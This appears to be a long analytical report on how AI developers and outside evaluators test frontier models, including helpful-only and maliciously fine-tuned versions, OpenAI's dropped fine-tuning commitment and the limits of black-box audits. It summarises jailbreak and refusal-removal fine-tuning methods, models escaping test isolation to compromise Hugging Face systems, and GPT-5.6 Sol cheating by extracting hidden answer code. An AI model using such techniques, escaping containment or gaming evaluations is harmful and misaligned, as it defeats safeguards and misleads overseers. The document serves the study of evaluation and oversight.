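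Attackers can also use tools that did not exist when OpenAI ran its tests. The researchers gave the model fairly simple software, and they cite earlier work in which better software for tracking progress and delegating subtasks improved results. Many of the model's cybersecurity failures were of a kind that such software might reduce. The researchers' own attempts at improvement gained little, which is some evidence that no easy gains were available in 2025. But anyone with a copy of the weights can try again with newer methods.

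The comparison with o3 is reassuring only if one also assumes that OpenAI was right to place o3 below High. The researchers did not give o3 the same dangerous training. A mistake about o3 would also be easier for OpenAI to correct, since it could tighten the safeguards or withdraw the model. An open-weight model with the same scores therefore needs a wider safety margin.

Qi et al. (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, similarly found that evaluations can easily make safeguards meant to survive fine-tuning look more durable than they are. They recommend limiting claims to specific, well-defined threats. For gpt-oss, the defensible claim is that an attacker with roughly the resources OpenAI assumed, using the methods of mid-2025, would probably have fallen short of experts at troubleshooting laboratory work. That was useful evidence for a release decision,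 but it doesn't cover every later attacker.

### How the results have aged

OpenAI's newer closed models do much better on some of the same tests. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* lists scores of about 54% on virology and 60% on molecular biology. The fine-tuned gpt-oss scored 36.4% and 48.8%, although its virology test left out questions that depend on images. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model scored well above the expert benchmark on unpublished protocols, while both o3 and the fine-tuned gpt-oss fell below it. However, OpenAI used 156 questions for Astra and 52 in the earlier study.

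Published protocols are an exception. According to the same system card, Astra scored only about two points higher than o3 and well below the expert benchmark. Because Astra misses this benchmark despite doing so much better on other tests, missing it is weak evidence that a model lacks dangerous abilities. The low score of gpt-oss on that test is therefore less reassuring than it seemed in 2025.

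Models have also started to complete simulated network attacks. The blog monkfrom.earth reports that in tests by the UK AI Security Institute, GPT-5.5 completed one such attack in two of ten attempts and Claude Mythos Preview in three of ten. These results are not directly comparable with the zeros from 2025, because the institute's simulation differs from OpenAI's, but they show that leading models no longer typically score zero.

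OpenAI had maliciously fine-tuned a closed model, o4-mini, in a comparable way before gpt-oss and shared some of the results with outside reviewers. The published tests of later closed models mostly involve a smaller change. SecureBio tested a helpful-only version of GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI's system card for Astra includes results from a helpful-only version. Those tests address the model's willingness to help with dangerous tasks, but don't try to make it more capable by training it on them.

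An attacker choosing a model today would probably start with a newer one than gpt-oss. According to the headline of The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, open-weight models had caught up with the best closed ones in capability by 2026. Even if that is exaggerated, a developer that compares its model only with existing open-weight models can now justify releasing one much more capable than gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open-weight models might eventually reach High, and wrote that developers would then need new approaches, such as ways to stop people from training a model for certain tasks.

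## Did OpenAI test the fine-tuned versions it promised to test?

In December 2023, long before it tested a maliciously fine-tuned version of gpt-oss, OpenAI promised to test fine-tuned versions of its models in general. In 2025 Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, and the *Financial Times* questioned whether OpenAI was keeping that promise, because its reports included no such results for its newest models. OpenAI defended its methods but did not say whether it had run the tests.

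### The original commitment

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) describes how the company planned to measure and limit catastrophic risks in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and model autonomy. OpenAI would rate each model from Low to Critical in every area, before and after mitigations.

For the rating before mitigations, OpenAI wanted to test the worst case it knew of. It said it would evaluate base models with carefully chosen prompts and "fine-tuned versions designed for the particular misuse vector without any mitigations in place". A misuse vector is a particular way of causing harm, so for biological weapons OpenAI would have to train a copy of the model on relevant biology. OpenAI also said it would repeat the evaluations often enough to catch any significant change in ability, including whenever the effective computing power behind a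 model more than doubled.

Earlier in the same document, OpenAI says that "fine-tuning or other domain-specific enhancements", such as tailored prompts, may bring out more of a model's ability, and that it will test models enhanced in this way. Testing with tailored prompts alone might satisfy this looser passage, but it would not satisfy the later one, in which OpenAI promises to test fine-tuned versions as well as prompted ones.

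OpenAI could release a model only if its rating after mitigations was Medium or lower, and the company would use the rating before mitigations to guide how well it protected the weights.

According to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025), OpenAI first changed the framework in April 2025. The original promise therefore still applied when the company released o1 and o3-mini.

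### What Adler and the Financial Times found

In his essay *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, Adler wrote that only OpenAI had committed to testing versions specially trained for a dangerous task. He called this vision "truly laudable", but after reviewing OpenAI's public reports, he found it unclear whether the company was keeping this commitment. He thought all leading companies should run such tests, and that those unwilling or unable to could still make smaller improvements.

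One commenter objected that the most capable version of a model doesn't exist yet at release, because people later build better tools around it. Adler largely agreed, but replied that companies sometimes already have specialized versions for internal use and don't seem to test those either. His reply is convincing, because a developer can test a model it already has.

In April 2025, the *Financial Times* made the more direct accusation that OpenAI had fine-tuned only an older, less capable model for such tests and had never reported how newer models such as o1 and o3-mini would score after fine-tuning. Adler told the newspaper that if OpenAI was not keeping its commitment, "the public deserves to know", and that without these tests companies might be underestimating the worst risks of their models. *Need Longer AI Testing Time* (Goldbach, 2025) reproduces the article at length.

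The article mainly reported that OpenAI's testing had become shorter and less thorough, according to eight people familiar with it. Testers had six months with GPT-4, and one of them said that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months. Some testers of o3 had less than a week. Fine-tuning a model for a dangerous domain is hard to do on such a schedule, because the company must first hire experts and assemble specialized data.

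### What the o3-mini card does and does not say

OpenAI's (2025) system card for o3-mini contains the fine-tuned result at the centre of the dispute. OpenAI tested whether models could use software to complete three tasks related to laboratory work. The first involved AlphaFold, a program that predicts protein structures, the second required finding a published virus genome, and the third required ordering DNA. A fine-tuned version of GPT-4o succeeded 10% of the time on the AlphaFold task and never on the other two. OpenAI listed several versions of o3-mini in the same table but did not describe any of them as fine-tuned. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* also notes that the card mentions a fine-tuned result only for GPT-4o.

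The fine-tuned GPT-4o's score was a poor substitute for a test of a fine-tuned o3-mini. Every listed version of o3-mini found the genome more than 90% of the time, whereas the fine-tuned GPT-4o never did, so nobody could tell from GPT-4o's results how much further training would have improved o3-mini. OpenAI also did not say in the table what it had fine-tuned GPT-4o to do, so that version may not have been the kind it had promised to test.

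Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI says it used "custom model training, scaffolding, and prompting where relevant" to bring out dangerous abilities. (Scaffolding is software that helps a model use tools and work through long tasks.) OpenAI also lists "custom post-training" among its techniques for trying to test the worst known case. These phrases could mean that OpenAI trained o3-mini on dangerous tasks, but they could equally refer to the training that made the model's pre-mitigation version helpful-only.

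Other parts of the card favour the second reading. OpenAI defines its pre-mitigation models as ones it has trained to be helpful even when a request is unsafe, and the definition does not mention teaching them biology or hacking. Ten radiological and nuclear experts used one version for "worst-case scenario testing", and the only special feature OpenAI mentions is its lack of refusal training.

One of the scores also suggests that OpenAI did not train the pre-mitigation version in the skill being tested. On 108 questions about errors in laboratory protocols, the pre-mitigation o3-mini scored 18% and the ordinary version 23%. With that training, the pre-mitigation version would probably have scored at least as well as the ordinary one, although the gap is only about five questions and could be chance. The score is weak evidence about the whole testing programme, because OpenAI could have trained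 a separate version and left it out of the card.

OpenAI was no more specific in other public statements. In a February 2025 update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) said it used "specialized capability elicitation" to uncover worst-case scenarios. That phrase can refer to fine-tuning or to careful prompting.

### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI told the *Financial Times* that it had shortened its evaluations by making them more efficient, partly through automation. It said developers had no standard recipe for techniques like fine-tuning, but it was confident that it was testing as well as it could and that its reports explained its methods openly. It also said that it tested its models thoroughly and mitigated their risks, especially catastrophic ones. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had "a good balance of how fast we move and how thorough we are".

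OpenAI was right that there was no standard recipe. Developers have to choose the data, the training method and how much to spend, and a weak attempt could make a model look safer than it is. But OpenAI made its promise in 2023 without a standard recipe, and it could have described whatever method it chose. Its claim of transparency is harder to accept, because readers of the o3-mini card can't tell what "custom model training" involved or which model received it.

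The newspaper also reported that OpenAI ran some safety tests on earlier snapshots instead of the models it released. A former OpenAI technical staff member called this bad practice, and OpenAI replied that the snapshots were "basically identical" to the final models. OpenAI was much clearer about which versions it tested in the o3-mini card, where it says it used a near-final snapshot for outside red teaming and for two persuasion tests with human participants, and the final model for everything else. A similar statement about fine-tuning would have answered Adler's question.

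### How the April 2025 framework changed the promise

Within days of the *Financial Times* report, OpenAI replaced the 2023 document with version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which differs in several ways that affect the dispute.

| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals in the tested version | No mitigations in place | A negligible rate of safety-based refusals |
| Fine-tuning for a dangerous domain | Promised for each misuse vector | Given as an example of what to do if OpenAI will release the weights |
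| Outside checks | Independent audits, at intervals set by OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group or on request from its leadership or board | Outside evaluations if OpenAI decides a model warrants them and they are available and feasible |
| Who sees the results | The board and staff | The public as well, for major releases, though OpenAI may summarize or redact them |

Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, report Adler's criticism that OpenAI no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models and was "quietly reducing its safety commitments". He also said he was happy overall to see the framework updated, and that the work "wasn't strictly required". *OpenAI just gave itself wiggle room on safety* quotes him at greater length, including his complaint that OpenAI left the change to testing out of its list of revisions.

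He was largely right on both counts. The list of revisions has an entry about elicitation, but OpenAI presents it as "more detail" on its approach and says it will consider a range of techniques. A reader who didn't compare the two versions would not learn that OpenAI had dropped a specific promise. The framework still uses fine-tuning as its example of how to test a model before releasing its weights, but OpenAI no longer commits to testing fine-tuned versions of closed models.

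There is a reasonable argument for the narrower rule. OpenAI now adjusts its tests to the access it expects attackers to have, and someone who can only send prompts to a closed model can't retrain it. The company also says it releases better models more often than before and needs evaluations that can keep up. It plans to rely mainly on automated tests, with occasional "deep dives" that may involve experts or laboratory studies. This lets it save its most expensive methods for models that might be close to a threshold.

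But the argument depends on OpenAI keeping its weights secure. A thief would have the same access as someone who downloaded an open-weight model. The 2023 framework used a model's pre-mitigation rating to decide how much security it needed, so if OpenAI leaves fine-tuning out of that rating, it could underestimate what a thief would gain and protect the weights too little. OpenAI does acknowledge in version 2 that any single round of elicitation gives a lower bound on a model's ability, but that doesn't show how far above the bound a fine-tuned model might score.

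### What OpenAI has reported since

OpenAI had the methods to do this kind of testing by mid-2025. It had adversarially fine-tuned gpt-oss, in work that METR reviewed, and had earlier given the closed model o4-mini comparable training. These cases do not show whether OpenAI had used those methods on o1 or o3-mini while its original promise was in force.

OpenAI's published results for later closed models come mostly from helpful-only versions, including those of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. This broadly fits the 2025 framework, which calls for testing a version that rarely refuses. But in some biology tests of Astra, OpenAI instead used the ordinary model and adjusted the scores for refusals.

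Fine-tuning would no longer change OpenAI's cybersecurity rating of its strongest model, Astra. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that Astra was its first model to reach Critical, the highest level in its framework. Fine-tuning would be more informative in biology, where a model that falls short of a threshold in its helpful-only form might reach it with training.

OpenAI has also run cybersecurity tests with reduced safeguards. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says that models in these tests got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This shows that testing models with fewer protections carries its own risks. A version with extra training in hacking could be more dangerous still, so a developer would need stronger containment before building one.

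OpenAI has not restored the 2023 promise in the documents it has issued since. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with Californian and European rules, again treats elicitation results as a lower bound but does not mention fine-tuned versions in its account of risk assessment. In August 2026, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it would revise the Preparedness Framework. The changes it described concern monitoring, alignment and security during training. A month later, according to *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI was still working on a framework to set out its new practices.

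### Do results for one version cover "Pro"?

A related dispute in March 2026 concerned GPT-5.4 Pro, a stronger configuration of GPT-5.4. OpenAI had treated results for a weaker version as covering Pro. But OpenAI says in its 2025 framework that its evaluations should approximate what an attacker could get from a model, "including by using the highest-capability tier of system settings". On a plain reading, that means testing the strongest configuration that customers can use.

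The framework also lets OpenAI skip some repeat tests. It applies to a new release only if the release could plausibly reach a threshold that existing safeguards don't already address. For example, if the standard version has already reached High in biology and the same safeguards protect the stronger version, a second test for High would add little.

Results for a weaker configuration are much less useful when they fall just below a threshold. Suppose the threshold corresponds to a score of 60, the standard version scores 56, and the stronger settings add six points. The standard version's result would suggest that both configurations were below the threshold, even though the stronger one would score 62. OpenAI warned in the o3-mini card that longer attempts at a task were likely to bring out behaviour its tests had missed, which is a good reason not to assume that stronger settings make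 no difference.

### Silent reports and missing tests

Adler and the *Financial Times* mainly compared what OpenAI had promised with what it had published, although the newspaper also had inside sources. The comparison shows convincingly that the o3-mini card contains no clearly labelled result for a fine-tuned o3-mini, but it can't show that OpenAI never trained one. OpenAI had not promised in 2023 to publish every result, and it shared some of its o4-mini findings privately with outside reviewers, so it could have run a test without reporting it in full to the public. Adler accordingly limited his accusation to saying that it was "not clear" whether OpenAI had followed through.

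The independent audits that OpenAI promised in 2023 could have settled the question, because the auditors would have reproduced its findings or reviewed its methods. OpenAI could also settle it for o1 and o3-mini by stating whether it trained such versions and, if so, how they scored.

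## Why can users of a closed model not confirm the claim?

Customers can use only the released product, but the developer's claim is about a different version that its own staff tested. OpenAI's customers could not have learned from any answer by o1 or o3-mini whether OpenAI had trained private copies of those models on dangerous tasks. Customers also can't learn from a product's answers whether its developer tested a helpful-only version.

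Consider the claim "we tested a helpful-only version and found no dangerous ability". It is reassuring only if six things are true.

| What has to be true | What an API user can observe | Why this doesn't settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The helpful-only version existed | The released model and its documents | The released model would behave the same way if nobody had made another version |
| It came from the released model or an equally capable one | How well the released model does harmless tasks | The user can't run the hidden version to compare |
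| Its refusals were really gone | How often the released model refuses | One version's refusal rate says little about another's |
| The testers tried hard enough | What the user's own prompts and tools achieve | If the user does worse, refusals may be the reason |
| The tests came before the release decision | The dates of the release and the system card | A card published on release day can describe tests that finished after the decision |
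| The developer reported the results completely | The results it published | Unpublished results leave no trace in the product |

The part of the claim that users can come closest to checking is that the helpful-only and released versions were equally capable. If a developer publishes its helpful-only version's score on a harmless public test, a user can run the same test on the released model, and a large gap would suggest that the two weren't equally capable. OpenAI published scores for both versions of GPT-6 Astra, but those tests relied mostly on unpublished laboratory data, so users can't repeat them.

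Whether a developer has reported all its test results is probably the hardest part of the claim to check. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that public information rarely shows the precise conditions of a test or whether a company softened or withheld negative findings. If a developer ran ten tests and published eight, users could not tell from the product's behavior that two were missing.

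### Which model is answering?

Users can't always be sure they are testing even the released version of Claude Fable 5, because Anthropic's apps pass requests flagged by classifiers to Claude Opus 4.8. The apps tell users when this happens, but users who discard those answers are left with only the questions that the classifiers didn't flag.

Fable 5 also launched with a safeguard that did not notify users when it took effect. If someone asked for help developing frontier AI models, Anthropic planned to make the answers less effective, for example by altering the prompt or the model's internal activity. Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes the company's original statement that these safeguards "will not be visible to the user". After an outcry, Anthropic reversed the policy within 48 hours and began openly sending such requests to Opus 4.8.

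The hidden safeguard was meant to affect only about 0.03% of queries. But while it was in place, anyone who got a poor answer about training a language model couldn't tell whether the model lacked the skill or Anthropic had intervened. Users knew that intervention was possible only because Anthropic had disclosed the safeguard in its system card.

### Estimating the hidden version's ability

Users can still infer at least some of what a helpful-only version could do. If the released model completes a task, a version made from the same weights presumably can too, unless removing the refusals damaged the model.

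Users can most easily look for successes by asking questions too mild to trigger refusals, as Bowen and colleagues did with multiple-choice chemistry. The score is only a minimum for the model's ability on those questions. The method also favours textbook knowledge over practical skill, so it can make a model look more dangerous than it is. It can also miss a dangerous skill that the model would show only in tasks it refuses.

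Broad safeguards also limit the questions that users can ask a model. Mowshowitz estimated that Fable 5's safeguards interrupted about 5% of ordinary queries, and could not use the model to discuss its own system card.

Jailbreaks let users ask about dangerous tasks directly, but they can make the answers worse, a loss researchers call the jailbreak tax. In experiments on Llama models, *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) found that one method cut accuracy on a set of mathematics problems by up to 91%, while another had no effect.

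Jailbreaks reduce the performance of stronger models less, according to *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers, who work at Anthropic, applied 28 jailbreaks to five Claude models. To compare scores with and without a jailbreak, they used multiple-choice science questions that the models would answer either way. They tried ten ways of prompting with each jailbreak and kept the best result, as a determined attacker would. Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost 33.1% of its score on average, while Opus 4.6 lost only 7.7% when it could reason at length. The strongest attack, Boundary Point Jailbreaking, adds text that gets a question past the classifiers without changing the question itself. It lowered Opus 4.6's score by just 2%.

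If a user tried to correct a jailbroken score for this loss, the result would depend on how large they assumed the loss was. Suppose a model scores 60 on dangerous tasks with a jailbreak. If the jailbreak reduced its score by 7.7%, the corrected score would be 65. But in a preliminary test of Opus 4.6 on an agentic task, jailbreaks reduced performance by an average of 40%, which would make the corrected score 100.

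Users can measure the loss on harmless questions, but they can't tell whether it is the same on dangerous tasks, because the released model won't attempt those without a jailbreak. Zhu and colleagues used a helpful-only version for their agent test, but customers can't use one.

Many users will not find a working jailbreak, and those who don't will learn only about the safeguards. According to Mowshowitz, specialists at the UK AI Security Institute needed two days to jailbreak Mythos 5 for longer cybersecurity work, and 2,000 private submissions attacking Fable 5 produced no universal jailbreak.

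Fine-tuning services let customers try to make their own helpful-only version of a model by training the refusals away. Screening blocked some earlier attempts, and other attempts removed only some of the refusals or made the answers worse. FAR.AI's *Jailbreak-Tuning* describes a method that avoided these problems with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. It warns that a company releasing any model that customers can fine-tune is in effect also releasing a version that will help with harmful requests.

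A customer's version may still score lower than the developer's own helpful-only version would, because the customer's training may damage the model or leave some refusals. If the training examples also teach the dangerous skill, they raise the score, which can then no longer be treated as a minimum for a version that has only lost its refusals.

This method will soon be unavailable for OpenAI's models. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, organizations that had never used its self-serve fine-tuning have been unable to start since May 2026, and existing customers won't be able to begin new training from January 6, 2027.

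### Refuting a ceiling is easier than confirming it

Suppose a developer reports that its helpful-only version scored 50 on a test and calls this the worst case. If an outsider gets the released model to score 65 on the same test, graded the same way, and the gap is too large to be chance, then the developer's estimate was too low. If the outsider gets only 40, they learn only that the model can score at least 40, and its real limit might be 50, as the developer said, or 80.

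*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) explains this asymmetry by treating an audit as a statistical test. In the paper's notation, a system *f* meets a requirement if *g*(*f*) ≤ 0. For a limit on the worst harm, *g*(*f*) = max ℓ(*f*(*x*), *x*) − η, where ℓ measures how harmful the system's output is for an input *x*, the maximum is taken over all inputs that the requirement covers, and η is the most harm allowed. A single output with harm above η shows that the system fails. An auditor who finds no such output can't conclude that the system passes, because an untested input may still break the limit.

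The auditor's starting assumption therefore determines who has to supply evidence. If the auditor presumes that a system complies, the auditor has to find evidence that it doesn't, and the company has little reason to disclose anything. The company has to supply evidence of compliance if the auditor presumes that the system doesn't comply. Users who believe a system card until they can refute it are presuming compliance, even though they have few ways to find contrary evidence.

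Neither result would show what the developer did. If the outsider scores 65, the developer may have never run the test, used a weaker snapshot, or tested honestly with worse prompts. The outsider might score 40 whether the developer tested carefully or not at all.

### Is black-box access enough for an audit?

An auditor with black-box access can send a system inputs and see its outputs, but can't look inside it. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that such an auditor can show a problem exists but can't rule one out. There are too many possible inputs to try, so the results depend on which ones the auditor chooses. The auditor also can't study a filter separately from the model behind it. A developer that knows the tests can change how the model answers them without fixing the underlying flaw.

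Casper and colleagues want auditors to have white-box access, which includes the weights and the ability to fine-tune them to look for dormant abilities. They also call for "outside-the-box" access to information such as code, documentation and internal test results. For a claim about a helpful-only version, these records matter at least as much as the weights. An auditor with the weights could measure the version's ability and check whether it still refuses, but would need the records to learn when the company tested that version and which results it left out.

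Cen and Alur argue that auditors should have at least black-box access, because the same training data or method can produce models that behave differently, whereas a system's outputs are direct evidence about it. Black-box tests are also cheap and work on many kinds of model. These are good reasons to test products this way, but customers can't send inputs to the helpful-only version. Cen and Alur also accept that black-box tests can't reveal a developer's process or intentions, so they disagree with Casper and colleagues mainly about how much more access auditors usually need.

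The term "black-box" can cover very different situations. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) count querying a helpful-only version before release, with its classifiers off, as black-box access. Customers who can use only the released product have less access. Charnock and colleagues warn that the product's safeguards can hide the model's true ability, and that query limits may keep results from being statistically significant.

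Much of the customers' difficulty therefore comes from lacking access to a helpful-only version. If they could query one, they could measure its ability much better, even without seeing its weights, though they still might not find the best prompts.

Apollo Research (2026) makes a related argument about loss of control, a different risk from misuse. It warns that governments and outside evaluators may soon struggle to verify rigorous safety claims without deeper access.

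### Why developers keep these versions private

The best reason to keep a helpful-only version off the public API is that anyone could use it to get the help the safeguards are meant to block. Charnock and colleagues note that even an approved evaluator with bad intentions could use one to help with a cyberattack.

Theft is a weaker reason to refuse access if outsiders only send queries, because the weights stay on the developer's servers. The risk grows with deeper access: someone who can see the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words may be able to work out parts of its design. Developers also worry about exposing trade secrets, such as how they select training data. RUSI (2026), a British defence and security think tank, consulted 39 experts, including some from frontier AI companies, to map the risks of different types of access. Assessing each type separately is more useful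 than treating access as all or nothing.

OpenAI says that access or infrastructure needs can make it impractical for outsiders to run some evaluations themselves. Casper and colleagues suggest that companies may also fear what an audit would reveal, since evidence of weak performance or poor risk management could damage their reputation and possibly make them legally liable.

These concerns justify keeping the model private, but they don't justify much secrecy about how the developer tested it. A developer could publish the refusal rate of its helpful-only version, the date of the snapshot and the number of tests it left out, with little benefit to attackers or competitors. The case for withholding full transcripts is stronger, because they might contain hazardous information.

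### Reasons to believe a developer anyway

A detailed claim is more believable because other people can contradict it. Anthropic reported how many transcripts its staff reviewed for Mythos 5 and how the helpful-only version hesitated in eight of them. Inventing such an account would be much riskier than falsely stating that the company found no dangerous ability, because employees who worked on the tests could dispute the details.

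Admitting a mistake is also some evidence of honesty, especially when customers could not have discovered it, as with Anthropic's correction about grading in its Mythos 5 card. The company had earlier corrected several figures in which "Mythos" appeared instead of "Fable". But small corrections like these do a company little harm, and it could make them while hiding a much more damaging result.

A company's reputation gives it a reason to tell the truth if it expects people to discover a lie. Customers are unlikely to discover one about a version they can't use, so the risk of discovery comes mainly from employees and outside testers. A good reputation for testing also doesn't guarantee that a company will keep its promises. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) credits Anthropic with "strong elicitation" in its tests for scheming and for the ability to do AI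 research. It also urges Anthropic to restore the credibility of its commitments after the company weakened its promises to pause development.

Companies may also keep quiet to protect their reputations. Anthropic faced an outcry over Fable 5's hidden safeguard because it had disclosed the safeguard, and another company might conclude that it would be better off saying nothing.

The threat of legal liability might deter a company from lying, but it also gives the company a reason to be vague. A regulator with access to the records could easily check a statement that a helpful-only version refused 1% of requests, but would struggle to disprove a claim that the company had tested it "rigorously".

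Brundage and colleagues propose that independent auditors use non-public information to check companies' claims, so that the public doesn't have to rely on the companies' honesty. They describe four levels of assurance, and at the highest, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. They say audits at the two highest levels are not yet technically or organizationally feasible.

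## What can evaluators with special access confirm?

Developers give some outside evaluators things that customers never get, such as a helpful-only version, unpublished test results or an interview with staff. Charnock and colleagues divide this access into three parts: access to the model, information about it, and time to test it. An evaluator may have plenty of one and little of another, so a developer's statement that outsiders tested its model can mean many things.

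### What each kind of access can establish

Evaluators who can use the helpful-only version can confirm that it exists, count how often it still refuses, and measure its ability with tests the developer did not choose. But they can't confirm where it came from this way, because they usually reach it through an API and see only its answers, not its weights. The developer could connect them to a weaker snapshot, by mistake or on purpose. Evaluators who also have the ordinary model can look for signs of a weaker snapshot by giving both versions the same harmless tasks.

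Internal results can show an evaluator which unpublished tests a company ran and how hard it tried to get the model's best performance. Charnock and colleagues give the example of whether a company tested fine-tuned variants, which readers of OpenAI's o3-mini system card could not work out. But evaluators see only the files the company hands over, so they would need to search its original logs to find a result it left out.

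Interviewing staff takes little effort and can settle questions that documents leave open, such as which model snapshot produced a score. The answers are most useful when the evaluator can check them against records.

The best check on a particular score is to rerun the test with the same version, prompts and tools. This requires the developer to keep that version available, even after newer ones replace it. Charnock and colleagues say such stable access also stops developers from reporting only their best runs. Transcripts are a partial substitute, since they show whether a model refused or misused its tools, but not whether the developer picked them selectively.

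Evaluators often have little time. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR got an early checkpoint of GPT-4.5 a week before the model's release, according to a METR page archived by Longterm Wiki. A week may be enough to run existing tests, but evaluators need longer to design new ones, fix faults in their software and find out why a model failed.

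### METR's review of the gpt-oss tests

METR's October 2025 review of OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning of gpt-oss shows how much outsiders can learn by reading documents and asking questions. According to METR, OpenAI gave the reviewers an early draft of the paper by Wallace and colleagues, a detailed description of the training data and tasks, and transcripts of tests. The transcripts and the draft's preliminary results came from o4-mini, which OpenAI had fine-tuned before gpt-oss. The reviewers then met OpenAI's researchers to ask for clarifications. METR does not list access to either fine-tuned model among what it received.

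OpenAI also decided what the reviewers could recommend. They could propose better elicitation or further tests, as long as these were relevant to catastrophic risk and OpenAI could carry them out within 14 business days using data it could obtain. METR did not assess gpt-oss as a whole or say whether OpenAI should release it.

METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent.

| Urgent recommendation | What OpenAI did |
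|---|---|
| Check the test on published laboratory protocols more thoroughly | Fixed problems that had inflated scores and retested all the models |
| Train the model on biology data more like that test | Added protocols into which o3 had inserted errors |
| Plot how scores rise with more computing at test time | Published a plot for one test |
| State what computing power, skill and data the attacker has | Defined the attacker in the paper |
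| Separate refusals from lack of ability | Published results for a version with only its refusals removed |
| Explain the criteria for rating a model High | Described a "holistic process" without publishing the criteria |

METR concentrated on the protocol test because it could decide a model's rating. In earlier measurements, o3 had scored above the expert baseline on the other three biology tests but not on this one. Fixing the test lowered scores, which made the models look safer, while the added training data gave gpt-oss a better chance of scoring highly. Both changes made the result more believable, and METR could suggest them without using the model.

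By METR's count, OpenAI implemented five of the six urgent recommendations but only three of the other eleven. It adopted two of METR's six proposals for additional tests. OpenAI counted nine adopted recommendations and METR counted eight, probably because OpenAI thought it had clarified the criteria for High, while METR considered that recommendation only partly addressed.

In its model card, OpenAI explains why it declined three of its reviewers' recommendations, but it declined eight from METR alone and gave METR its reasons privately. One of the three was to estimate how well an attacker could do by using a stronger closed model and turning to gpt-oss only when that model refused. OpenAI replied that its closed models rarely refused the harmless stand-in tasks, so the exercise would reveal little about real malicious ones. That is a fair criticism of the method, but it leaves the risk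 from combining models unmeasured.

METR could compare the published paper with its own recommendations, but it had to trust OpenAI about the final experiments, which took place after the review. When METR asked again about the criteria for High, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biological and chemical risk. Pre-registering a threshold means fixing it before seeing the results, so that nobody can change it afterwards. OpenAI did not tell METR what the thresholds were or how it had chosen and registered them, so METR also could not check that they had stayed the same. METR suggested that developers could share their thresholds with the public or with reviewers before each evaluation.

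METR did the review under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve METR's post. METR says it did not change its conclusions, but at OpenAI's request it made one material edit, removing a reference to differences between the draft and the published paper from its discussion of the criteria for High. Those criteria were the subject of the urgent recommendation that OpenAI had only partly addressed. Readers can't find out how the draft and the published paper differed.

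Unlike METR, SecureBio had access to the fine-tuned gpt-oss and tested it. SecureBio found that it generally did better than an ordinary DeepSeek R1-0528, though uncertainty about DeepSeek's browsing software made the comparison less reliable. The model card includes only OpenAI's summary of these findings. OpenAI then compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with two newer models, Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2, and concluded that they were competitive with it. That conclusion supported the case for release, but the card cites no outside test of it.

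### Who has received versions without safeguards?

| Evaluator | Model | Version | Where the findings appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecureBio | gpt-oss-120b (2025) | Fine-tuned for biology | OpenAI's model card |
| SecureBio | GPT-5.6 Sol (2026) | Helpful-only | SecureBio's own report |
| SecureBio | GPT-6 Astra (2026) | Helpful-only, plus three others | OpenAI's system card |
| METR | GPT-5.6 Sol (2026) | "Railfree", plus the final checkpoint | METR's own post, which OpenAI approved |
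| Expert red teamers | Claude Mythos 5.1 (2026) | "Generally" helpful-only | Anthropic's system card |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Not named | "Reduced or removed safeguards" | Not stated |

METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol shows that access to a version without safeguards doesn't guarantee a clear answer. METR (2026) measured the model's time horizon, which is the length of software task, in human working time, that it can complete half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. For example, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The estimated time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it discarded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these figures robust. It still judged that the model fell short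 of OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, relying partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and partly on other test scores that OpenAI had shared.

Anthropic says in its Mythos 5.1 card that it engages external evaluators to test versions with harmlessness training, without it, or both. The evaluators' own statements confirm little of this. METR's statement in the same card, about AI research skills, describes ten business days of API access with the model's reasoning visible, but does not mention a version without harmlessness training. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly et al., 2026) tested whether models would sabotage safety research, using a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5. It found no confirmed sabotage, but the snapshot frequently refused to take part in the research, so it was probably not a helpful-only version.

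Neither account contradicts Anthropic. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model would sabotage research needs the version that people will use, and refusals interfere much less with tests of AI research than with tests about weapons. The better evidence that outsiders used a helpful-only version comes from the biology tests, where Anthropic's panels included external experts. But readers learn what those experts thought from Anthropic's summary of their ratings and comments.

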